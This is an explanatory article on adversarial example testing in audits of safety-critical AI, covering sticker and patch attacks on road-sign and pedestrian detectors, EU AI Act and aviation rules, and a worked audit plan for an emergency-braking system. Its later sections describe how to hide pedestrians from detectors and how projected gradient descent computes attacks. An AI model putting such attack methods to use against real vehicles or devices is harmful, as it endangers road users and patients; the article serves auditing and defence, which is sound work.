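# Adversarial example testing in pre-deployment audits of safety-critical AI

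## What are adversarial examples, and what is a pre-deployment audit?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or chosen to make an AI system err, often by changing a normal input slightly. A pre-deployment audit examines a system against stated requirements before it enters service. Adversarial examples are relevant to audits of AI that controls or advises on something that can hurt people, such as a vehicle, an aircraft, a medical device or a power network. For example, an auditor who knows that a camera system recognises ordinary stop signs may still want to know how it responds to one that somebody has tampered with.

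Stop signs are the usual illustration because of an experiment by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They computed a pattern of black and white stickers, fixed it to a real stop sign and photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. Their image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, here 17 American road signs) labelled it "Speed Limit 45" all 15 times. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Without the stickers, it classified every frame correctly, so an ordinary test on clean stop signs would have shown no fault.

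The experiment was narrower than its fame suggests. It tested a classifier the researchers had built themselves, not a car's driving system. They computed the stickers with full knowledge of the classifier's internals, which auditors call white-box access. They also cropped each picture by hand to match the clean pictures they had worked from. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" about 70% of the time and gave a wrong label of any kind about 90% of the time. Many of the errors were close calls. For example, at five feet and 45 degrees to the side, the classifier put 0.37 of its confidence on the speed limit and 0.31 on the stop sign.

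Percentages like these are attack success rates, the share of attempts that cause the failure the attacker wanted. Eykholt and colleagues counted a picture of a stickered sign only if the classifier got the clean sign right from the same position. This was to exclude mistakes the classifier would have made without the stickers.

### Malicious and accidental failure

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting cybersecurity specifications for AI, numbered prEN 18282. The May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines an adversarial example as an "input that includes a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" and leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It is a draft for comment, not yet a European Standard, so the wording may change.

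The definition doesn't quite fit if taken literally. It doesn't mention intent, so it would include a splash of mud that happened to confuse a camera, although the draft's scope does describe adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake. "Small" also hardly describes stickers that anyone can see from the pavement. Intent is the better criterion because it separates adversarial examples from two other things that auditors test for and that look much the same in a picture.

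Adversarial examples differ from ordinary noise, such as the grain in a photograph taken at dusk, and from rare or changed conditions, such as low sun, snow on the sign, or a hospital's new X-ray machine whose images look different from the ones the model learned from. Nobody is trying to make the model fail in either of those cases. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the X-ray example in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis of the EU's 2024 law on AI.

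Data poisoning also involves an attacker, but the attacker tampers with the training data, so the fault is already in the model when it is deployed. An adversarial example changes the model's input rather than the model itself, so a model trained on clean data can still fail on one.

As Nolte and colleagues read the EU's AI Act, Article 15(4) covers accidental errors and faults under the name "robustness", and Article 15(5) covers deliberate manipulation under the name "cybersecurity". Machine-learning researchers, however, call resistance to deliberate manipulation "adversarial robustness", so a company that describes its product as robust may mean that it resists either accidental faults or deliberate manipulation. Nolte and colleagues call the legal split artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate causes.

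*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tested road-sign classifiers against shadows and patches of light as well as stickers. A tree could in principle cast the same shadow as an attacker, but the attacker searches for a shadow that works and can cast it again. A failure that chance would produce once in a billion drives may therefore occur whenever an attacker wants it to, so a correct estimate of the accidental failure rate can be useless for judging the risk from an attack.

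### Why a small change can have a large effect

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a very simple model has to decide whether it shows a stop sign. The model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 10,000

Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a clean picture of a stop sign scores 1. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about five steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Most people would not notice the change.

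An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, from 1 to −1, and the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign.

If the changes stay the same size but a coin toss decides the direction of each, every pixel still moves the score by 0.0002, but the movements mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, so a typical random disturbance leaves the score around 0.98 or 1.02. To flip the answer, the total would have to fall fifty standard deviations from its average, and the chance of that is below one in 10⁵⁰⁰. A tester who tried random disturbances for a lifetime would almost certainly never see the model fail, even though an attacker could make it fail in one try.

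This is why random testing can miss what an attacker finds. The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), but the numbers above are illustrative. In general, with n pixels, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on each change, the aligned attack shifts the score by εmn. Random changes shift it by roughly εm√n if the weights are of similar size. The attacker's advantage is the ratio of the two, √n, which is 100 in the example and grows with the number of pixels.

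Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25, in whichever direction was worse for the model, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, but people can still read the images because they are almost pure black and white. The researchers also tried training networks on images with random noise to make them more resistant. These networks still got 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits wrong, about the same as a network trained without noise.

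Unlike a weighted sum, the deep networks in modern vision systems pass the picture through many layers with non-linear steps in between. They therefore have no single list of weights for the attacker to follow, and the most damaging direction differs from picture to picture. Goodfellow and colleagues thought such networks were still close enough to linear for the argument to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts them, finding that a network's response was markedly less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The arithmetic explains why aligned changes can do so much more than random ones, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how badly a particular network will fail.

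The gap between random-perturbation robustness and worst-case robustness is easy to find in deep networks. Random-perturbation robustness means a low probability of error when the input changes randomly within a set limit. Worst-case robustness means correct behaviour on every input within that limit, including the one an attacker would pick. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both on an ordinary image network with no special defence. The network stayed correct 97.6% of the time under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, counting only pictures it had classified correctly without noise. Under a strong attack, its accuracy was zero.

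### From 2013 to current models

The term dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell, yet AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, labelled one after another as an ostrich. An average distortion of 0.058 made one small network misclassify every handwritten digit, while random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5%. They described adversarial examples as "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. They also found that many inputs that fooled one network fooled another trained on different data, so an attacker may not need access to the target network. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks and introduced a fast way to generate them. Eykholt and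 colleagues later demonstrated attacks on physical road signs.

The networks in those papers are long out of date, but current vision models still have the weakness, some much more than others.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested the 2017 sticker method on four newer classifiers trained on German road signs. Two were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Accuracy fell from 96–99% on clean pictures to 50–67% with the stickers. They computed the stickers using an older network rather than the four they tested, so an attacker with direct access to those four would presumably do better. The paper's proposed defence recovered 2 to 5 percentage points of accuracy.

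In a broader test, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared how six object detectors and five small vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request, find people in a scene. They optimised a separate patterned patch for each model and placed it on the middle of the person. Covering part of a person can be enough to defeat a detector, so they counted only the pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch. The patterned patch then defeated between 9% and 78% of detections, depending on the model, and neither type of model was reliably safer. Several of the vision-language models mostly failed by drawing a box in the wrong place instead of drawing none. This is arguably worse in a vehicle, because the software that uses the model's output receives what looks like a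 normal detection. The patches were pasted into image files, and nobody wore a printed one in front of a camera.

Large commercial models can also be fooled. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe a subtly altered panda as a dog. Newer models show some signs of improvement. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), one attack succeeded about 69% of the time against two small GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% of the time against two small GPT-5 models. None of these models is the newest in its line, and the improvement may have continued.

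Developers can also train a model to resist attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 image classifiers trained this way and published between 2018 and 2024. On a standard set of tiny photographs, the most robust classifier was right 75.3% of the time under attacks that changed each pixel by up to about 0.03. On a harder set of larger photographs, with half that limit, the best classifier was right about 64% of the time. This training also makes models less accurate when there is no attack. The 75.3% model was right on 93.6% of unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model.

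### Who audits, and what the words mean

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do serious physical damage. This depends on how the system is used, so a pedestrian detector is safety-critical in a car's emergency brake but not in a photo album. The AI Act's category of "high-risk" systems overlaps with this definition but is wider. It includes AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, and also AI that decides on university admissions, where a mistake can be serious without injuring anyone.

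The company that developed the system nearly always tests it first. It may hire an independent test laboratory, either for equipment it lacks or because customers would not trust the company's own results. For some products, EU law requires a check by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products before sale. Regulators sometimes examine products themselves, as in aviation, where the authority approves each new type of aircraft. EU law calls the developer that puts a system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". The term "operator" covers both, along with others in the supply chain such as importers and distributors.

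People use "audit", "conformity assessment" and "certification" almost interchangeably, which can mislead when a company advertises a result. An audit is any systematic examination against stated criteria, and it may produce only a confidential list of faults. A conformity assessment determines whether a product meets the legal requirements that apply before sale or use. Depending on the product, the provider may carry it out alone or may need an outside body. Certification is an outside body's written statement that something, such as the product or the company's quality management, meets a named standard. A company can therefore complete a conformity assessment without showing the model to an outsider, or hold a valid certificate for a model that nobody has tested with attacks.

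Auditing AI is also harder than auditing most software. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a paper by German testing companies, the federal office for information security and research institutes, gives three reasons: there are too many possible inputs to test them all, behaviour depends heavily on training data, and people cannot easily interpret what goes on inside the system. The toy model above illustrates the first problem. With 11 permitted brightness values per pixel (the original and five steps either way), a single 10,000-pixel picture has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ permitted variants. In 2022 the same group judged that audit methods for security, safety and robustness needed the most further work, while methods for documentation and risk management were fairly mature.

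No auditor can try every attack, so someone has to choose which ones to try. A threat model narrows the choice by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the stop-sign experiment, the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, knew the classifier's design and weights, and could put things on the sign but could not control the car. Eykholt and colleagues justified assuming this much knowledge by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of the model, and that defences should start from the strongest attacker.

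The perturbation budget is the limit on how far the input may change. In the worked example it was 0.02 per pixel. For physical objects it takes other forms. Eykholt and colleagues confined their changes to graffiti-like areas of the sign's surface and to colours a printer can reproduce, while Liang and colleagues allowed a square patch half as wide as the shorter side of the box around the person. A budget that is too tight leaves out changes any vandal could make, while one that is too loose allows changes that would make human drivers fail too, such as painting over the word STOP.

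An auditor also needs to know the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, including road types, weather and speeds. If a manufacturer restricts a lane-keeping system to motorways, the system should never encounter a stop sign, so testing it with a sign altered with stickers would be largely wasted. A system meant for country roads at night would need much more testing than a straight approach at 20 mph.

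Even within that domain, a wrong label is only a model-level failure, an error by the AI component. It becomes a system-level failure if it changes what the whole vehicle does. A car that takes a majority vote across several camera frames, or whose map shows a stop sign at the junction, may well stop anyway. Nolte and colleagues note that the AI Act sets requirements for whole systems, while most research evaluates models.

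## Which rules and standards call for adversarial testing?

As of December 2026, none of the laws covered here sets a score that a safety-critical AI system must reach under attack. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, and most of those duties will never apply directly to cars or aircraft. The most specific provisions on testing are in a draft European standard and in aviation guidance that isn't yet binding.

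These texts are not equally binding. A company must obey a law, but it may ignore a standard if it can show in some other way that it meets the law. Following the standard is usually easier. Guidance describes what a regulator is likely to expect from applicants, and the regulator can change those expectations.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The main duty is in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, and it applies only to high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must also include, "where appropriate",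 measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

Nolte and colleagues read "where appropriate" as requiring a provider to at least assess the training data, the pre-trained components, the model and its inputs one by one, and then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system. A provider might reasonably conclude that no measure against adversarial examples is appropriate for a model that reads a sealed temperature sensor inside a turbine, because an attacker would have to open the turbine first. That conclusion would be hard to defend for a model that reads a camera pointed at a public street. The general duty to be resilient is not qualified by "where appropriate", so a provider that leaves out a particular measure must still meet that duty. This stricter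 reading seems the better one, but no court has ruled on it, and none is likely to before the duties apply.

The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer from this wording that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, since a provider has less control over what outsiders do. The difference may be small in practice, because both duties depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some risk to remain. Nobody can foresee every attack, and attackers adapt to defences. The state of the art also advances, so a system that was resilient enough in 2028 may fall short in 2030 even if the system itself has not changed.

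The EU AI Act's explicit duty to test comes from Article 9 rather than Article 15. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale or use, against metrics and thresholds the providers set in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. Together, these provisions make it hard to comply without some adversarial testing wherever adversarial attacks are a realistic risk, but they don't specify which attacks to try or how strong the attacks should be.

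That choice gives a provider some room to make its product look better. Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on normal inputs and accuracy on altered ones, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. The gap can mislead even when the metric stays the same. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 60% to 58% under attack and another's falls from 95% to 85%. The first has the smaller gap, but the second is more accurate with or without an attack.

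Under the Act, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The provision does not mention cybersecurity, the heading under which the Act covers adversarial examples, but its wording is broad enough for the Commission to include benchmarks for them.

### Who must comply, who checks, and when

The Act reaches safety-critical products by several routes:

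| Where the AI is used | How Article 15 applies | Who checks before sale or use | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of power, water, gas and heating supply, and of road traffic management | Directly | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Directly | Whoever medical device law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new requirements in the machinery regulation | Whoever machinery law requires | By 2 August 2028 |
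| Cars | Through future rules for cars | The vehicle approval authority | No date set |
| Aircraft | Through future aviation rules | The aviation authority | No date set |

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems, which Annex III of the AI Act lists by use, and by a year for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards and the national supervisory bodies were late.

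A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can also keep selling identical units without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy a brand-new scanner in 2031 whose AI never had to meet the Act's requirements on adversarial examples. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may discourage providers from redesigning old models to resist attacks, because doing so could subject them to the full set of high-risk duties. The recital explaining the exemption doesn't settle whether retraining the same network would count as a significant change.

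The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", on which the high-risk classification often depends. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI feature that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't have a safety function just because it is part of a regulated product. The failure criterion matters for adversarial testing because a camera feature still meets the definition if fooling the camera can endanger someone, even if the provider calls the feature driver assistance.

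Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside assessor (a "notified body"), according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, do need a notified body unless they have applied the relevant standards or common specifications in full. The Act therefore requires no outside check of the AI that helps keep a power network safe, although an attack there could affect far more people than an attack on one machine. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

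For medical devices and the other products in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law that already covers the product, and the assessment must include the Act's requirements. If a notified body takes part, it can ask for more tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It also has some rights of access to the model, under certain conditions. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an outside party to test a product with adversarial attacks before sale, but the notified body decides whether such a test is needed.

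Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and accepted as a way of meeting the law. Under the amended text of the EU AI Act, a manufacturer can use that option for a high-risk system only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own "common specifications", covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. There is no harmonised standard on AI cybersecurity yet. If there is still none in August 2028, and the Commission has issued no specifications either, these manufacturers will have to get an outside assessment.

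That body may not know how to attack a model. Existing notified bodies for these products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and the authorities will use codes to classify them by the product laws and types of AI they can assess. One code, for example, covers machine-learning systems that process images and video. Security testing has no separate code, so a manufacturer can't tell from the codes alone whether a body has experience with adversarial examples.

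Two other provisions could change how Article 15 applies. Under the first, an AI system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital parts. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so this route avoids a second assessment but doesn't remove the duty to provide that protection. It is mainly useful for infrastructure, since the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and most cars and aircraft. The second provision lets the Commission exempt products from parts of Articles 9 to 15 if the laws covering those products already give equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these exemptions.

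### Why cars and aircraft are mostly outside the Act

Cars and aircraft already need approval from a public authority before they go into service, under laws much older than the AI Act. Lawmakers didn't want a second approval system alongside the first, so they listed these laws in Section B of Annex I. Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to products covered by Section B.

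Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has instead had to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new technical rules for those sectors. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven further articles of the civil aviation regulation that gained such a clause, which extends this duty to more of the Commission's rule-making powers.

For cars, the Commission only has to take Article 15(5) into account, so it could decide that existing rules are good enough and write nothing about adversarial examples. Its duty is firmer for machinery. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but it also obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's own, including Article 15, and must apply by 2 August 2028, so factory robots may face a binding rule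 on adversarial examples before cars do.

The Digital Omnibus made real-world testing easier for Section B products, such as cars and aircraft. Its new Article 60a lets member states allow trials that check these products against Articles 8 to 15, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The trials could in principle include driving a car past an altered road sign, but manufacturers don't have to run them.

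### The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity

Article 15 leaves the detail to standards, and CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 for Article 15(5). If the Commission accepts it as a harmonised standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. A provider could still comply in another way but would have to show that its approach meets those requirements.

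The draft standard prEN 18282 went out for public comment in May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had been published by then. The rest were still in development, after the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Following prEN 18282 therefore does not yet give a presumption of compliance with the Act.

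The public sample contains the introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and a full list of headings. Clause 11.5, under "Verification and testing requirements", covers adversarial testing. After some general requirements, it has separate parts on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. It makes sense to separate these, because an auditor with white-box access to a road-sign classifier may get a very different result from one who can only send it pictures. Reports that don't state what the attacker is assumed to know are hard to compare.

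Other headings suggest that adversarial testing would be one part of a larger programme. Clause 11.2 covers "life cycle triggers", presumably events after which the provider must test again. Separate clauses cover testing for poisoning and confidentiality attacks, and red-team testing, in which a group acts as a real attacker would. Clause 10.3 covers measures against adversarial attacks and uses the same verbs as the Act: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

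Clause 11.9 of CEN and CENELEC's document covers acceptance criteria, so a pass mark would go there. The headings don't show whether the clause contains any numbers, but the page numbers suggest it is only a few sentences long. In the German standards body's edition, it starts on the same page as the clause before it and the first three parts of the clause after it. It is therefore very unlikely to contain a table of scores for different products. More probably it tells providers how to set and justify their own criteria, though this is a guess from the layout.

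One principle in the standard's introduction is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every possible attack. Another allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is realistic, because methods that work for a small image classifier may be impractical for a very large model. It also means that two companies could both follow the standard after doing quite different amounts of work.

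The draft's definitions leave unclear which attacks the testing clause covers. The definition of an adversarial example limits the size of the change to the input, but "model evasion" includes any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The clause on measures covers both terms, while the testing clause has only "adversarial" in its headings. It would be odd if this let a provider leave out stickers and patches, and the final version could easily rule that out.

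### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published more detail on testing than the lawmakers have. Its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 (2024), covers AI that assists people or works with them as a team, such as a system that helps a pilot find the runway. EASA calls it a first set of objectives, "not definitive or detailed guidance", but may still refer to the objectives in individual certification projects, so applicants have good reason to consider them.

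EASA's paper covers adversarial inputs under two headings, security and robustness. For security, objective IS-01 is that applicants identify security risks that could affect safety. EASA suggests that they consider "evasion" attacks, which use adversarial examples, and "oracle" attacks, which send a model many carefully chosen inputs to learn how it behaves, often to prepare for a more serious attack. Under IS-02 the applicant documents its defences, and under IS-03 it verifies that they work. Risk must be at an "acceptable level", which depends on the certification rules for the product. The paper doesn't specify an acceptable attack success rate.

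Objective LM-13 concerns the robustness of a trained model in adverse conditions. The suggested tests include rare cases within the operational design domain (such as snow or fog for a camera), inputs from outside that domain, and "adversarial" test cases. EASA loosely describes adversarial cases as those that are not based on the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour, so an unusual input could qualify even if nobody designed it to cause an error. But EASA also suggests using optimisation software to imitate an adversary searching for an input that defeats the model, which is much closer to a real attack. A separate objective, LM-12, covers ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise.

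Engineers usually convert a trained model before installing it, for example by changing how it stores numbers so that it runs on the aircraft's computer. EASA's Objective IMP-10 is that applicants also test the converted model in adverse conditions, but the list for this objective includes only rare cases and inputs from outside the domain, not adversarial cases. Another objective, IMP-06, is to check that conversion hasn't harmed the properties the applicant defined for the model. That check covers resistance to attack only if the applicant defined it as one of those properties. Otherwise, the converted model could go into service without anyone testing it against attacks.

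EASA notes that no commonly recognised protection works in all cases, and that the protection of an AI system may lose effectiveness faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants such systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks. A runway-finding camera, for example, could warn the pilot and withdraw its guidance. Testing the model alone wouldn't show whether the aircraft can do this, because it depends on the whole system.

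Certification rules for large aircraft and helicopters already cover security threats, described as "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. This wording fits a hacked data link better than a pattern painted beside a runway. The pattern involves no electronic connection, but it may cause the same error as tampering with the camera's data.

EASA is developing formal rules for AI in aviation. It published its first proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, for consultation in November 2025, and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general provisions to particular parts of aviation. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, have been writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on developing and certifying machine learning for aviation, with a target date of June 2026. Applicants may eventually use it to show that they developed a system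 properly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and plans for further work but does not include an adversarial test that applicants must pass.

### Road vehicles, medical devices and general AI standards

UN Regulation No. 155, which is binding for new cars in the EU, requires manufacturers to assess the cybersecurity risks to each type of vehicle and test its protections before approval. The regulation's list of threats mostly covers attacks on computers and communications, such as forged messages and corrupted software updates, and doesn't mention adversarial examples. But manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, which an approval authority could reasonably take to include doctored road signs. The regulation doesn't specify what proportion of attacks a car must withstand.

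The car industry's voluntary specification on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), mainly covers accidental dangers caused by the limitations of an AI component, mistakes in its development and random hardware faults. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity engineering for vehicles. Putting stickers on a stop sign to fool a car's AI is hard to assign to either standard, because the attacker exploits a limitation of the AI without breaking into any computer. If a company gives each standard to a different team, neither team could end up testing for this attack. Neither document sets a pass mark for such a test.

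Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. The law doesn't mention adversarial examples, but the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices does, under the name "model evasion". The guidance recommends that applicants explain how their security testing addresses the risks of the AI. It isn't binding, doesn't set a passing score, and lets applicants choose which attacks to test.

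The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers measuring the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1 (2021) surveys the available methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which mathematically prove how a network behaves over a range of inputs. A proof that covers the whole perturbation budget establishes worst-case robustness, so it is relevant to adversarial testing even when its purpose is only to guard against accidents. The series is voluntary, and users decide how large the budget should be and what result is good enough.

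## How do auditors design and run an adversarial test?

Auditors design an adversarial test by starting with the accident they want to rule out and working back to the inputs that could cause it. Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because its job is simple and a complete safety file for one such system is public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the requirements, design and safety argument for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. The file leaves out security because it follows a car-industry standard that excludes deliberate attacks. An auditor would have to add the adversarial part, but the file contains most of the information needed to plan it.

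### From hazards to a threat model

SMIRK has a radar and a forward-facing camera. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera picture to the pedestrian detector YOLOv5, a widely used network that draws boxes around the things it recognises. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the picture resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in midair. The car brakes only if the picture passes every stage.

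Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, either of which can kill. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that isn't one, which they call ghost braking. They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to correct, since the driver can still brake but can do nothing about a car that stops by itself. An attacker would try to cause the first hazard by hiding a person from the camera, or the second by making an object look like a person.

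SMIRK's design makes it much easier to hide a pedestrian than to cause ghost braking. An attacker who wants to cause ghost braking needs a real object in the car's path, because the software uses the camera only after the radar has detected something, and the camera image must then get past every stage. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to defeat only one stage. The second network is a particular worry because it rejects unusual images to prevent ghost braking, and a person in a garishly patterned jacket may well look unusual. The car could then fail to brake even though the detector had found the person, and a test of the detector alone would miss this failure.

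The threat model also depends on the operational design domain, which for SMIRK is a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. This excludes many published attacks, such as putting a pattern on the back of the car in front. An attacker could strike at night, but the system should be off then, and auditors need a separate test to check that it is. The remaining attacks mostly use things that people can wear, carry or leave in the road. For the first hazard, the threat model might be an attacker who wants the car not to brake for someone crossing the road, can print any pattern on that person's clothes but cannot touch the car, and knows the detector's weights. The last assumption is true for SMIRK because its trained model is public.

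The attack also has to last long enough. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 78 metres in four seconds and needs about 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². The attacker must therefore keep the person hidden for the first 54 metres, which takes 2.8 seconds, or 28 pictures at SMIRK's required rate of ten per second. SMIRK's published logic checks one picture at a time, so a single accepted detection among those 28 should stop the car in time. If an attack had an 85% chance of hiding the person in each picture, independently of the others, it would succeed on all 28 only about 1% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because consecutive pictures are so alike that real failures come in runs. The auditor should therefore decide in advance what counts as a failure. "The car did not stop for a person it would otherwise have stopped for" is a better criterion here than the percentage of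 pictures in which the person was hidden.

### Setting the perturbation budget

For digital attacks on images, a common limit on the change to each pixel is 8/255 (about 0.03, or eight brightness steps), according to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners.

This budget doesn't describe a realistic attack on a car, because someone who can alter individual pixels has already broken into the car's electronics and may have simpler ways to cause a crash. The test is still a reasonable first step, since it takes little compute, is repeatable, and lets auditors compare models, but it isn't enough on its own.

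Physical budgets are harder to choose, and researchers have chosen very different ones. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) used a sheet of A4 paper on a pedestrian's chest. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) covered the whole outfit, including sleeves and trousers, and left out only the face, eyes and hands. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated car stop for a T-shirt with a hidden stop-sign pattern. The car stopped only when they enlarged the pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a real stop sign, so whether it passed an audit would have depended on which pattern size the budget allowed.

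For SMIRK, it seems right for the perturbation budget for the first hazard to cover the pedestrian's whole outfit, because people already wear whatever patterns they like and a human driver would still see them.

### Attacking the model

Most white-box attacks are ways of solving one problem, which Schweighofer and colleagues write as:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean picture, δ is the change, f is the model and y is the right answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The condition limits the size of the change to the budget ε. With p = ∞, that size is the largest change to any single pixel.

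Projected gradient descent (PGD) approaches the solution in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))]

The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one per pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. At each step, the algorithm moves every pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The algorithm recalculates the gradient before repeating these steps, because a deep network's slopes change as the picture changes. To attack a pedestrian detector, the auditor replaces the loss with the detector's confidence in the box around the person and changes the pixels to lower it.

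Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes one forward and one backward run of the model. A hundred steps on each of 1,000 pictures takes 100,000 forward and 100,000 backward runs, which is manageable on a single graphics card. PGD can miss failures by getting stuck at a point where every small step makes the attack worse, and it depends entirely on correct gradients.

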